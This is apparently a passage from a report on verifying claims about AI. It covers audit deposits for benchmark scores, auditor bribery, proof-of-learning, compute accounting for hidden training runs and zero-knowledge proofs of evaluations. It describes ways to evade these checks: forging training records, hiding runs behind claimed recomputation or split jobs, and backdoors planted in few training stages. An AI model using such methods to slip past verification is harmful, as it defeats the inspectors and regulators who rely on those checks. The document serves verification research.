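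In a model by Shang and colleagues, three existing designs pass the simple deterrence test but still let a persistent cheat earn 1.5% to 8% more than an honest operator. The extra deposit needed depends on how long operators expect to stay. If operators value earnings 5% less for each day they have to wait, mainly because they may leave, the deposit has to be about 3.8% larger at these audit and penalty rates. But Shang and colleagues cite departure rates of 0.5% to 1.5% a day, which imply an increase of 13% to 39%.

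The Open Inference Market avoids this fault by taking an operator's entire deposit at the first confirmed cheat. A service with smaller penalties could instead require operators to restore the full deposit before they continue.

### A single benchmark claim

A leaderboard entry doesn't produce a stream of small payments that the host could hold back. Suppose a false score would be worth $50,000 to a start-up, the host audits 10% of entries, and audits catch 90% of false ones. The start-up has to stand to lose at least

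$50,000 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9) = $555,556.

At 5% annual interest, holding this sum for 30 days would cost about $2,300. A large developer could easily afford that, but a university group or a new company usually couldn't raise the deposit. An insurer or sponsor might guarantee the payment, but would first have to judge whether the laboratory was honest, and would probably charge laboratories without a record the most. Barbaccia and colleagues describe the same trade-off for paid computing, where weak detection requires larger deposits and so keeps out honest participants. Their formula reduces the deposit if cheating lowers the quality of the work and therefore the pay, but this doesn't help a leaderboard, because a false score raises the reward.

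With a false-flag rate of 1%, honest entrants would also lose an average of $556 per entry to mistaken verdicts. Auditing more entries doesn't change this average, because the required deposit falls in proportion.

The host can reduce the deposit much further by auditing entries before it publishes the scores. A cheat caught in time never receives the $50,000, so the deposit only has to outweigh the chance of getting away with it:

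L ≥ G × (1 − pd) ÷ (pd).

| Entries audited | Detection rate | Deposit if the cheat keeps the gain | Deposit if the audit comes before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $555,556 | $505,556 |
| 50% | 90% | $111,111 | $61,111 |
| 100% | 90% | $55,556 | $5,556 |
| 100% | 99% | $50,505 | $505 |

Many small laboratories could afford a $505 deposit. On a 1,000-question test, a host could audit every entry, because repeating 44 answers gives a 99% chance of detecting a claimant who falsified a tenth of the records. On PaperBench, the same detection rate would cost about $8,550 per entry. When audits are that expensive, a host could audit every entry that claims a top place, where a false score is worth most, and only a sample of the rest. If a false score in the middle of the table would bring $500, a 10% audit rate requires a deposit of about $5,600 when the cheat keeps the gain even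 if caught.

If each audit is easy to set up, repeating a few answers from every entry works better than repeating many answers from a few entries. Repeating 44 answers from one entry in ten gives a 9.9% chance of exposing the same lie. Repeating four answers from every entry takes slightly less computation and gives a 34% chance. But if 2% of honest answers change when repeated, about 8% of honest entries will show at least one mismatch among the four, so the host should follow up a mismatch with a larger audit before penalising anyone.

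Reputation can replace part of the deposit. A laboratory that earns $200,000 a year from customers who trust its scores would lose more than $556,000 if they all left for three years. A company that is about to close, or that can return under a new name, has much less to lose. Customers can also leave before any wrongdoing is proven. Some of Delve's customers said they were leaving while the company still denied the allegations against it.

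### What the law can take

Legal liability could in principle replace a deposit, because a court can fine a company that never posted one. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, Illinois' ban on false statements about catastrophic risk and safety compliance takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that only the state's Attorney General can seek the fines, which reach $1 million for a first violation.

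The law wouldn't cover most benchmark scores, such as a false result on a coding test. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill, bans false statements about catastrophic risk by any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its section on these penalties names only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million penalty would be less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. These developers can also be fined $1,000 a day for false information in their annual disclosure of owners and contacts, until they correct it.

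The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects companies that make honest mistakes, which lowers the false-flag rate. It also lowers the detection rate, because a dishonest company can argue that it believed what it said.

The engrossed text's main provisions set no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, though other laws, such as those against fraud, still apply. In September 2026, California passed a law regulating auditors. According to CalMatters' summary, *AB 1405* (2026), the state will set up a public register by 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers. Auditors must sign a statement that they followed the law's rules, and anyone can report misconduct. The state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, but the summary mentions no fine.

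For an auditor in California, L is therefore mostly the value of future business. If a place on the register is worth $1 million in future profits and the chance of losing it over a false report is 5%, the average penalty is $50,000. A client who offered more than that could make the false report worthwhile.

Other states' rules are less developed or less clear. California's earlier law on frontier AI also includes a civil penalty enforced by the Attorney General, according to the Legislature's summary. In New York, a developer must commission one independent audit when it first becomes large enough to qualify, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), but Latham & Watkins find no equivalent of Illinois' annual audit there.

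Prosecutors may also struggle to prove that an audit report is false. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes an objection from TechNet, a technology industry group, that auditors will have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. The group has an interest in avoiding audits, but if two competent auditors could reasonably reach opposite conclusions, a wrong conclusion is weak evidence of fraud. It is easier to prove that an auditor invented a test that never took place.

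### Checkers who stop checking

Deterrence also depends on auditors doing the audits. If deterrence stops all cheating, an auditor who skips the work and reports "no problem" will always be right. Once claimants realise this, they can cheat safely, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. Zhao and colleagues prove that if auditors report only pass or fail, and checking takes them any effort or money, no payment scheme can make honest claims and honest checking stable together, because someone will always do better by changing their behaviour.

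Paying auditors for each fraud they find helps only while fraud is common enough. Suppose a check costs $1 and always detects a false claim, and the bonus is $50. Checking is profitable if more than one claim in 50 is false. If only one in 1,000 is false, the bonus has to exceed $1,000, and any fixed bonus becomes too small as fraud approaches zero. A system that relied on bonuses alone would tend to leave just enough fraud to make checking worthwhile.

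The bonus for catching fraud has to stay below the penalty for committing it. Otherwise, one person could profit by submitting a fake from one account and reporting it from another. A large bonus might also tempt auditors to accuse honest claimants. Zhao and colleagues require accusers to name the exact part they say failed. An honest claimant can then show that part was correct, and the auditor pays a heavy penalty.

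The host can test an auditor by planting false claims, even if nobody else cheats, just as a regulator could plant dangerous transcripts. It can make these claims easily by altering a few answers in genuine records. The deterrence condition then applies to the auditor. If skipping a check saves the auditor $1, 5% of the claims are planted and an honest check finds 90% of them, the penalty for missing one has to be at least $1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9), or about $22.

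Zhao and colleagues' own scheme is designed for training runs. The claimant hides harmless irregularities in its work and commits to their positions, and the auditor is paid for each one it finds. The irregularities come in two kinds, so the auditor can't label every mismatch without investigating it. If a fifth of the work contains irregularities, the payment for each must be at least 11 times the cost of checking one part. The scheme would fail if the claimant secretly told the auditor where the irregularities were, and Zhao and colleagues don't model such collusion.

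### Auditors who help the cheat

Large penalties make bribery more attractive. A cheat facing a $556,000 loss would pay an auditor almost that much for a clean verdict. Suppose exposure would cost the auditor $1 million in future business, and a second auditor repeats one audit in five and detects 90% of false verdicts. The first auditor's expected loss from taking the bribe is $180,000, so accepting it is profitable. To outweigh a $556,000 bribe, the host would need to have about 62% of audits repeated.

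Choosing auditors at random after the claimant has committed makes it harder to arrange a bribe in advance. Using several auditors also helps. If 30% of auditors would take a bribe and the host picks three at random, all three are corrupt 2.7% of the time. Letting any one of them fail a claim therefore defeats most bribes, but nearly triples the false-flag rate, from 1% to 3%. With majority voting, two corrupt auditors are enough to pass a false claim, and at least two of the three are corrupt 22% of the time.

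Zhao and colleagues suggest that anonymity reduces collusion, because a claimant can't easily find out who will check its work. But an auditor who wants a bribe can still contact the claimant. Lin and Zhang also assume honest auditors, and propose cross-checks by several independent ones.

Companies that need an AI safety audit usually choose and pay the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the result. But an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to please the client. California's law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client during an audit. According to CalMatters, earlier versions of the bill would have extended the ban on accepting a job to 12 months after the audit.

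A regulator could choose the auditor at random from a register and collect the fee from the company. It could also have a second auditor repeat some of the work, but that auditor would need access to the evidence. The Illinois text lets a company stop auditors from copying or removing material, so the first auditor may have few records to hand over. It also gives regulators redacted copies of the reports, although the National Law Review says they receive the full versions. Redactions could hide the repeated passages that would reveal a copied report.

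### Gains larger than any penalty

Some claimants can gain more from a false claim than any penalty could take from them. If a false claim about its chips helped a start-up raise $100 million, deterring it would require a penalty of $100 million even if the claim were certain to be detected afterwards. The start-up may have spent the money by then, and its owners usually aren't personally liable for the company's debts.

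Investors can protect themselves by checking before they pay. If the check has a 99% chance of catching the lie in time, a deposit of about $1 million is enough. At 99.9%, about $100,000 is enough. Criminal charges, such as those in the Super Micro case, can also deter the people who carry out a fraud, because they would have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

A government that hides a training run for military advantage may have no reason to fear fines, bans or prosecution, so treaty inspectors would have to make the concealment itself difficult and expensive.

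## Checking claims about training runs and total compute

A government that wants to hide a training run must keep it out of the records it shows inspectors. Inspectors can therefore check whether each declared run took place as described, and whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the chips could have done. Customers who pay someone else to train a model and companies that accuse a rival of stealing one need similar evidence.

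Training proceeds in small steps, and each step depends only on the model's state just before it, the data and the settings. A checker with the right records can therefore start in the middle of a training run and repeat any short stretch, although there is no known way to check a whole run with little compute.

### What proof-of-learning records

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a procedure. At each step of training, software measures the model's errors on a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. One pass through all the data is called an epoch. The procedure is as follows:

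1. The developer starts from random weights, or from an earlier model that has its own record.
2. Every k steps, the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights. It also logs which examples went into each batch, their hashes and the settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.
3. The developer encrypts this record so that only the checker can read it, then signs and publishes it with a timestamp.
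4. The checker tests whether the starting weights look random.
5. The checker loads a checkpoint, repeats the next k steps with the logged data and settings, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint.
6. If the distance is below a set tolerance, the checker accepts that segment.

Without step 4, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky starting point. In an experiment with a small image classifier, the weights failed the test for randomness after an average of seven training steps, when the model was still barely better than guessing.

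The tolerance allows for rounding differences between computers, which build up as training continues. Jia and colleagues compared these differences with the distance between two models trained independently. Repeating one step of the classifier's training gave an error of about 0.1% of that distance. Repeating all 200 epochs from the same starting weights, with the same batches, gave about 95%, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. The checker therefore has to repeat short segments, each starting from a saved checkpoint.

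### How many segments to repeat

Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and skips the training in 50 of them. A checker who repeats 60 randomly chosen segments has about a 96% chance of repeating at least one that was skipped. The check takes about 6% of the full run's computation, or $6 million for a run that cost $100 million.

The chance of detection depends almost entirely on the share of false segments, so using shorter segments reduces the compute needed for the check. If the developer had divided the same run into 10,000 segments and skipped 500, repeating 60 would give nearly the same chance of detection with 0.6% of the run's compute. But the developer would have to save ten times as many checkpoints. *OVIG* (2026), a design in which a committee replays parts of a training run, leaves the segment length adjustable for this reason.

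Storing checkpoints can become a serious expense. If a model has 100 billion weights and each takes 12 bytes, including the running averages that the training software needs to resume, one checkpoint takes 1.2 terabytes and 10,000 take 12 petabytes.

*SciCheck* (2026) reduces this by drawing the sample during training. At the end of each epoch, the developer hashes that epoch's checkpoints together in pairs until one hash remains, then publishes it. A later random value, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, selects the segments to check. The developer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. Large language models often see most of their data only once, so their developers would need to do this more often, perhaps after every 1% of the run. The log also has to include restarts, because otherwise a developer could respond to an unlucky draw by blaming a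 hardware fault and redoing the epoch.

### How the original check failed

Jia and colleagues had the checker repeat the segments with the largest changes in the weights, rather than segments chosen at random, because they expected forged records to contain sudden jumps. They argued from theory and experiments that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training, but they did not prove this for every possible forgery.

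Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported forgeries that took less computation. They invented the checkpoints, then altered the training examples until training on them appeared to lead from one checkpoint to the next. The match only had to be within the verifier's tolerance.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack had worked only under lenient conditions. They couldn't get one version to work at all. Another succeeded with segments of 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, but failed when both were about ten times smaller. The checker sets both numbers, so it could have blocked the attack.

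However, Fang and colleagues also found forgeries that worked at any setting and took far less compute to make. The tolerance was a fixed distance, so a segment that barely changed the weights could pass no matter what data was listed in the log. A record made up of such segments passed even when the checker repeated all of them. The rule for choosing segments was also predictable. If the checker repeated the five segments with the largest weight changes in each epoch, a cheat could train honestly for those five and invent the rest.

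They left open whether someone who has a finished model could construct a genuine training path to it with less compute than the original training used. They found no practical way, but concluded that nobody can prove it impossible without a better understanding of how training works.

### Repairing the comparison and the sample

Later designs compare the error with how far the segment moved the weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, for example, use a version that they credit to Fang and colleagues:

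relative error = distance between the two end points ÷ average distance moved.

Suppose an honest segment moves the weights by 10 units and the checker's repeat ends 0.1 units away, a relative error of 1%. A forger claims that another segment moves the weights by 0.01 units, but the checker's repeat hardly moves them, so it ends about 0.01 units from the claimed result. A fixed tolerance of 0.5 units would accept both segments. The relative error of the forged segment, however, is 0.01 divided by 0.005 (the average of the claimed and repeated movements), or 200%, which is the highest possible value.

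If checkers choose segments at random after the developer has committed to the record, the developer cannot predict which segments they will repeat. *SEDULity* (2025), a design for a blockchain that rewards training, shares the work among several checkers, who each pick segments independently. Five checkers who each repeat 12 of the 1,000 segments are about as likely to find a false one as a single checker who repeats 60. If one of the five finds a fault, the others repeat the same segment before rejecting the run.

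Choosing segments at random works badly when only one is false. For example, a developer could join the beginning of one honest run to the end of another, so that only the segment at the join is false. Checking 60 of 1,000 segments at random would find it only 6% of the time. But the weights usually jump at the join, so the original rule of checking the segments with the largest weight changes would catch it. A checker should therefore rerun those segments as well as a random sample.

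### Testing whether a model trained on the stated data

Proof-of-learning is meant to stop a cheat from using less compute than an honest developer. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the harder problem of also catching a developer who trains in full and is willing to use extra compute to hide the training data, for example because some of it was forbidden.

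Under one protocol, the developer hashes every training example and combines the hashes with a number it chooses to produce a random seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one example produces a completely different order, so a developer can't use Zhang and colleagues' method of altering examples later to fit the checkpoints.

The checker can then test every segment without retraining. Models temporarily do better on examples they have just seen than on similar ones they haven't. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data from the segment before it, the developer probably didn't train on that data. Choi and colleagues estimate that these tests take 1.3% as much computation as training when the checker samples one example in 100.

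The test also gives a rough upper limit on how much data the developer skipped. The checker ranks a set of unseen examples by how much the model improved on them during the segment, and notes the cutoff for the bottom tenth. Skipped examples behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them should fall below that cutoff too. If 4% of the claimed training examples fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the data, and if 0.5% do, at most about 5%. A high limit doesn't prove cheating, so the checker would repeat that segment.

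In experiments with a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, these methods exposed joined runs, invented intermediate checkpoints and skipped data. The effect was stronger in larger models, tested up to a billion weights, but weaker near the end of training, when the adjustments become smaller.

Secretly added data is harder to find because the checker can't test examples it doesn't know about. Repeating a segment revealed the change when the researchers added 5% computer code to its data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data added to a few segments would go undetected, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations or a planted backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger.

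The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the data doesn't exist yet when the developer has to fix its order. A checker could repeat segments of the training using a log of the attempts, but would also have to confirm that the model made those attempts.

### Matching the rounding

A checker that could reproduce every rounding decision wouldn't need a tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved this across three types of Nvidia GPU in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. They calculated with 64-bit numbers and rounded to 32 bits after each layer of the model. This removes most small differences between GPUs, but not when two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and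 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the checker rounds them the same way.

The weights then matched exactly throughout training for an image model with 23 million weights and for GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and checking took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Requiring an exact match makes disputes easier to settle. If an auditor repeats the whole run and gets a different final model, the two sides compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons locate the first segment on which they differ. A judge has to repeat only that segment to see who is wrong. The auditor still has to repeat the full run, but a checker could use the same logs to repeat random segments instead.

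The logs are large, at about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2, although the checker needed only about 20 of the logged decisions. Srivastava and colleagues say that the original proof-of-learning would take more than 140 times as much space, a figure that assumes the developer saves the weights after every step. Saving them every 1,000 steps would take less space than the logs. Each step covered only 512 tokens, so at the same rate, Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run of 8.8 billion tokens would have produced over 300 terabytes of logs.

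A dishonest developer could also choose the rounding directions to favour one outcome. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the developer little power, because every available outcome still comes from the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis to future work.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao and colleagues designed their scheme only to make cheating unprofitable. They assign the random seeds in advance, set the tolerance too low to be worth exploiting, and check randomly chosen stages of training. The number of checks they need grows much more slowly than the run, so checking becomes a smaller share of the total work as training gets longer.

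Suppose a customer pays $1,200 for a training run that costs the worker $1,000, checks five random stages, and pays nothing if any is false. A worker who skips 10% of the training saves $100 but has a 41% chance of losing the payment, an average loss of $491. A worker who skips 1% saves $10 and loses $59 on average.

But someone who plants a backdoor in one of 1,000 stages has a 99.5% chance of escaping five checks, and may value the backdoor far more than the payment.

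### From small models to frontier runs

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed securing proof-of-learning against forgery and making it work at scale as unsolved problems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) still calls for tests to detect code and data designed to fool a partial replay. SciCheck and OVIG have since refined how developers commit to segments and how checkers replay them. There appears to be no published demonstration on a frontier model, and Srivastava and colleagues left training across many machines to future work.

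The checker would also need a lot of hardware. If a run takes 10^25 operations, one of its 1,000 segments takes 10^22. A server with eight chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% efficiency, would need 36 days to repeat one segment, assuming the model fits in its memory. Repeating 60 segments would take the same server almost six years.

Choi and colleagues suggest having the developer repeat a chosen segment on its own machines and save more checkpoints. If the developer divides the segment into 1,000 parts, the checker's server can repeat one in 52 minutes. A dishonest developer could run 999 parts honestly and fake the last one to reach the segment's claimed final checkpoint, so here too the checker should include the parts with the largest changes among those it repeats.

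The checker also needs access to the weights and data. Choi and colleagues propose providing it on a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer would publish only hashes, and bring the matching files to the cluster when the checker asks for them.

### Adding up everything the chips did

Even a perfect training record covers only the run that the developer declared. To show that it trained nothing else, the developer has to account for the rest of its computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which considers how companies that rent out computing power could help regulators, calls this compute accounting. It points out that a customer's total use is an upper limit on the computing power used for any single job.

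For a small customer, this limit can settle the question. Someone who rents 1,000 chips for ten days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, can't exceed about 8.6 × 10^23 operations. If a rule applies only to runs above 10^25 operations, the regulator doesn't need to know what the customer did with the chips, only whether the same customer rented more under other names or from other companies.

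A large operator has to account for its jobs one by one. Suppose it has 10,000 of these chips and they achieve 40% of their top speed on average. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they can perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations.

The verified uses should add up to this total. The table shows an invented example.

| Use in one month | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training a declared model | 4.0 × 10^24 |
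| Answering users' requests | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Experiments and evaluations | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Unexplained | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| Total | 10.4 × 10^24 |

A gap of 4% could come from idle chips or measurement error. But if the same gap appears every month, the total reaches 4.8 × 10^24 operations in a year, which is more than the declared training run used. Inspectors therefore have to add up the gaps over time.

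The estimate of the total matters as much as the list of uses. If the chips actually achieve 50% of their top speed, the site can perform 1.3 × 10^25 operations a month, and another 2.6 × 10^24 of those could go unnoticed. The estimate also depends on the number format, because many AI chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies the same reasoning to proving a negative. A developer could show that it trained nothing above a threshold by having every job verified without revealing its contents, and by showing that those jobs account for all of the site's capacity. An operator that runs scientific simulations could combine records of all its jobs to show that its chips did no AI work in a given month.

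Inspectors can repeat a random sample of the work instead of all of it. The 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours a month. If the operator misreports 1% of them, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one misreported chip-hour. Rerunning 300 chip-hours would cost around $1,250 at the median H100 price Basu recorded, about $4.18 an hour. The actual cost would be higher, because a chip that is training a large model constantly exchanges data with thousands of others, and the operator would have to save that data too.

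### Declaring a job larger than it was

Someone might claim more training than took place to impress investors. An operator hiding a forbidden training run might exaggerate how much computation its permitted jobs use, so that less seems to be left for the forbidden one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that says it uses 80% of its data centre to answer users' requests and 20% for training, when it is using the whole site to train one model.

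An operator can overstate its total compute by inventing jobs, which random replays should expose. It can also list one job twice, which inspectors can catch by comparing the records' hashes, as a leaderboard host can with duplicate entries. The hardest exaggeration to detect is overstating the computation a real job used, because all the job's results are genuine.

Recomputation makes such an exaggeration believable. During training, a model calculates many intermediate numbers that it needs again later in the same step. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares that a run took 10^25 operations when it took 1.5 × 10^25. The additional operations leave no trace in the finished model.

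If a site performed 1.5 × 10^25 operations but its operator declared only 10^25, inspectors would have to decide whether the other 5 × 10^24 were recomputation or a hidden run. If the operator declared the full 1.5 × 10^25, they would have to decide whether it really did that much recomputation. They couldn't tell by repeating segments of the training run, because the weights should match either way.

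Arithmetic can narrow the range. Choi and colleagues assume that running a model on some text takes about a third as much computation as training on it. Repeating all of that computation once would therefore raise a total of 10^25 to about 1.33 × 10^25. To justify 1.5 × 10^25, the operator would need to point to other repeated work.

Inspectors can also compare the reported training time with the time an efficient operator would need. At 45% of top speed, 10,000 chips need about 26 days for a run that requires 10^25 operations. An operator who achieves 45% but reports 30% can claim the run took 39 days, which leaves 13 days for a hidden run of up to 5 × 10^24 operations. To check the reported speed, inspectors could time a few segments of the run with the operator's own code on the same kind of machines. Even if the code is that slow, the operator may have slowed it deliberately, so a treaty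 could credit each job only with the time that efficient code would need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating the best achievable efficiency for a given job and set of machines as an open research problem.

An operator could also hide one large run by splitting it into several small ones and calling them unrelated. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that this could defeat rules that apply to each run separately. Proof-of-learning's test of the starting weights would help detect such splitting. If the second run continues from the first run's model, its starting weights won't look random, and the operator will have to show where they came from.

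### Meters, network taps and people

Some of the tools for measuring chip use already exist. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) uses counters built into Nvidia's GPUs to estimate how much of their arithmetic capacity is in use. It multiplies the share of time that the matrix-multiplying units are active by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. If the units are active half the time and the clock runs at 90% of its maximum, the chip is performing roughly 45% of the operations it could. The method needs no changes to customers' software, and the paper reports tests in production.

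It is meant to find wasted capacity. The counters include recomputation, which would help inspectors tell recomputation from idle time, but they don't show which job was running. An operator who controls the software that collects the readings could also change them before inspectors see them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes hardware that counts operations across many chips, but inspectors can't install it today because it is only a design.

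Measurements taken outside the chips are harder for the operator to alter if inspectors own the instruments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes power meters and other sensors, along with network taps that intercept data passing between chips to check whether it fits the declared job. Some versions could be added to existing machines, but the strongest would require new hardware around the chips.

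Power readings can show that chips declared idle are working. Suppose each chip and its share of the server use one kilowatt more when busy than when idle. If an operator declares 500 of its 10,000 chips idle but secretly uses them, the site draws an extra 500 kilowatts, which a meter would easily detect. If the operator had declared those 500 chips busy with another job, the site's power use might be almost the same as if they were running that job.

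| Evidence | What it could show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and data logs | Whether a declared run leads to the declared model | Developers already save checkpoints; researchers have tested outside checks on small models |
| Counters in chips | How busy the chips are | In use for efficiency; tamper-resistant counting is a proposal |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared jobs | Proposed |
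| Power meters | Whether chips are busy | Meters exist; using them to verify AI jobs is a proposal |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Hidden projects and false records | Usable now, with uncertain results |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that operators can probably get around the technical measures until researchers make substantial progress. It describes whistleblower programmes as the most ready option because they need no new technology. A forbidden run on thousands of chips could involve many engineers and technicians, any of whom might report it. How well this works depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are.

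## Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware

To repeat part of an evaluation or a training run, a checker needs the model's weights, which many companies won't hand over, and a machine that can run them, which many checkers can't afford. Zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware can both give the checker something that takes little computation to check instead. A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets anyone confirm, usually within seconds, that a model the claimant has committed to gave a certain output, without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes the claimant a great deal of extra computation. Attested hardware is a processor that signs a statement of which code it ran. It adds much less computation, but the checker has to trust the processor's manufacturer and whoever has physical control of the machine.

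### Proving an evaluation

South and colleagues demonstrated proofs of evaluation results in 2024 on a range of small models. Their procedure works like this:

1. The company publishes a hash of the model's weights.
2. Software converts the model into a fixed set of equations that all hold only if every step of its arithmetic is correct.
3. The company runs the test in the ordinary way and records each input and output.
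4. For each question, the software produces a proof that weights with the published hash turn that input into that output.
5. The company combines the proofs into a score.

For example, a tiny model might multiply two inputs by two secret weights, add the products and replace a negative total with zero. If the inputs are 3 and 2 and the weights are 4 and −5, the products are 12 and −10 and the output is 2. The equations are p = 3v, q = 2w and s = p + q, where v and w are the weights. The pair (s, output) must also appear in a table of allowed pairs, such as (2, 2) and (−3, 0). The company has to prove that it knows values of v, w, p, q and s that meet these conditions, without revealing those values.

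A real model produces trillions of such equations, and checking them one by one would take as long as running the model. Proof systems use random tests instead, much as Freivalds' test does for a single matrix product. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common one, sumcheck, which lets a verifier confirm the sum of a long list without adding it up.

Suppose the list is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the claimed sum is 10. The formula 1 + 2x + y produces the four entries when x and y are each 0 or 1. The claimant adds the formula's values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 3 + 4x. The checker confirms that this gives 3 at x = 0 and 7 at x = 1, which add up to 10. It then picks a random number, say x = 5, where the expression gives 23. The claimant substitutes x = 5 into the original formula and sends the result, 11 + y. The checker confirms that this gives 11 at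 y = 0 and 12 at y = 1, which add up to 23. It then picks y = 7, where the expression gives 18. The claimant then has to prove, from its commitment to the list, that the original formula gives 18 at x = 5 and y = 7.

A claimant who said the sum was 11 would have to send a false expression, such as 3 + 5x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false one almost certainly gives the wrong value. The claimant then has to send another false expression, and the final comparison with the commitment exposes the false claim. Each round halves the list, so a billion entries take about 30 rounds. To make a proof that anyone can check later, the software derives the random numbers from a hash of the earlier messages instead of getting them from a checker.

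South and colleagues describe several ways to turn individual proofs into a score. The simplest is to publish all the proofs with the model's outputs, so that readers can calculate the score themselves, along with things the company didn't report, such as whether a face-recognition model makes more mistakes on some groups of people. But a competitor could train a copy of the model on the published outputs. To keep the outputs secret, the company can instead publish a further proof that all the others are valid and that the outputs average to the claimed score. This takes more computation, and somebody has to check the code that calculates the score. For a programming test, the further proof would also have to cover running the programs that the model wrote.

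### What proofs cost in 2026

The table gives some measured proving times. The figures for nanoGPT come from South and colleagues, and the rest from Xia and colleagues.

| Program and model | Work proved | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, nanoGPT with 250,000 weights | One token | 46 minutes | A 219-gigabyte key file |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 with 270 million weights | Reading 1,024 tokens | 21 minutes | 260 gigabytes of main memory |
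| zkLLM, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights | Reading 2,048 tokens | About 25.5 minutes, extrapolated from one of 32 layers | 29 gigabytes on the GPU |
| VeriLoRA, a model with 13 billion weights | One step of fine-tuning a small add-on, with 2,048 tokens | 5.5 minutes | 56 gigabytes on the GPU |

These programs prove different things on different machines, so their times can't be used to rank them. Still, proving has become much faster since 2024, when a single token from a model about 28,000 times smaller than Llama 2 took longer to prove. Memory is still a hard limit. Xia and colleagues couldn't get DeepProve to work with a 7-billion-weight model in any configuration they tried, and the VeriLoRA run needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte card has.

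Proofs are slow to produce partly because they use exact arithmetic on numbers up to about 256 bits long, while AI chips are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The software also has to account for every intermediate value, not just the weights and the answer. Checking a proof is usually quick, though in VeriLoRA it took 14% to 31% as long as proving.

Now consider a multiple-choice test with 1,000 questions, each 2,048 tokens long, which the 7-billion-weight model answers with a single letter. At 25.5 minutes per question, the proofs take

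1,000 × 25.5 ÷ 60 = 425 GPU-hours.

At the Hugging Face article's rate of $1.50 an hour, this costs about $640. Without proofs, an A100, the card Xia and colleagues used, could run the test in about four minutes at 40% of its top speed, for roughly 10 cents. Halving the length of the questions would lower the cost of the proofs only to about $450, because some of the work depends on the size of the model, not the length of the text.

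Xia and colleagues say that proving one layer took 249 times as long as the ordinary computation. That ratio implies that the ordinary computation took 0.19 seconds, about what an A100 should need for all 32 layers. If that time covers the whole model, a complete proof takes about 8,000 times as long as the ordinary computation.

If every token of a written answer needs its own proof, answers of 500 tokens each would raise the cost from $640 to $320,000. Newer programs prove a whole answer at once. DeepProve's developers report proving up to 86 tokens a minute for the small Gemma model. At that rate, the 500,000 tokens would take about four days.

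A start-up called Attestable claims to be far faster, at 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-weight Gemma model on one H100. If that is correct, proofs for 500,000 tokens would take under three hours and cost about $11 at the median H100 rent that Basu recorded, so cost would no longer be a serious objection for models of this size. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable labels the results as alpha and that, by 12 August, the company had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the benchmarks. The company also hadn't said which proof system it uses, so nobody else could assess whether the proofs are secure.

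No one appears to have published a proof for a frontier model. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, 1,000 proofs for a 400-billion-weight model would cost about $36,000, not including any extra spending on memory.

### Proving a random sample

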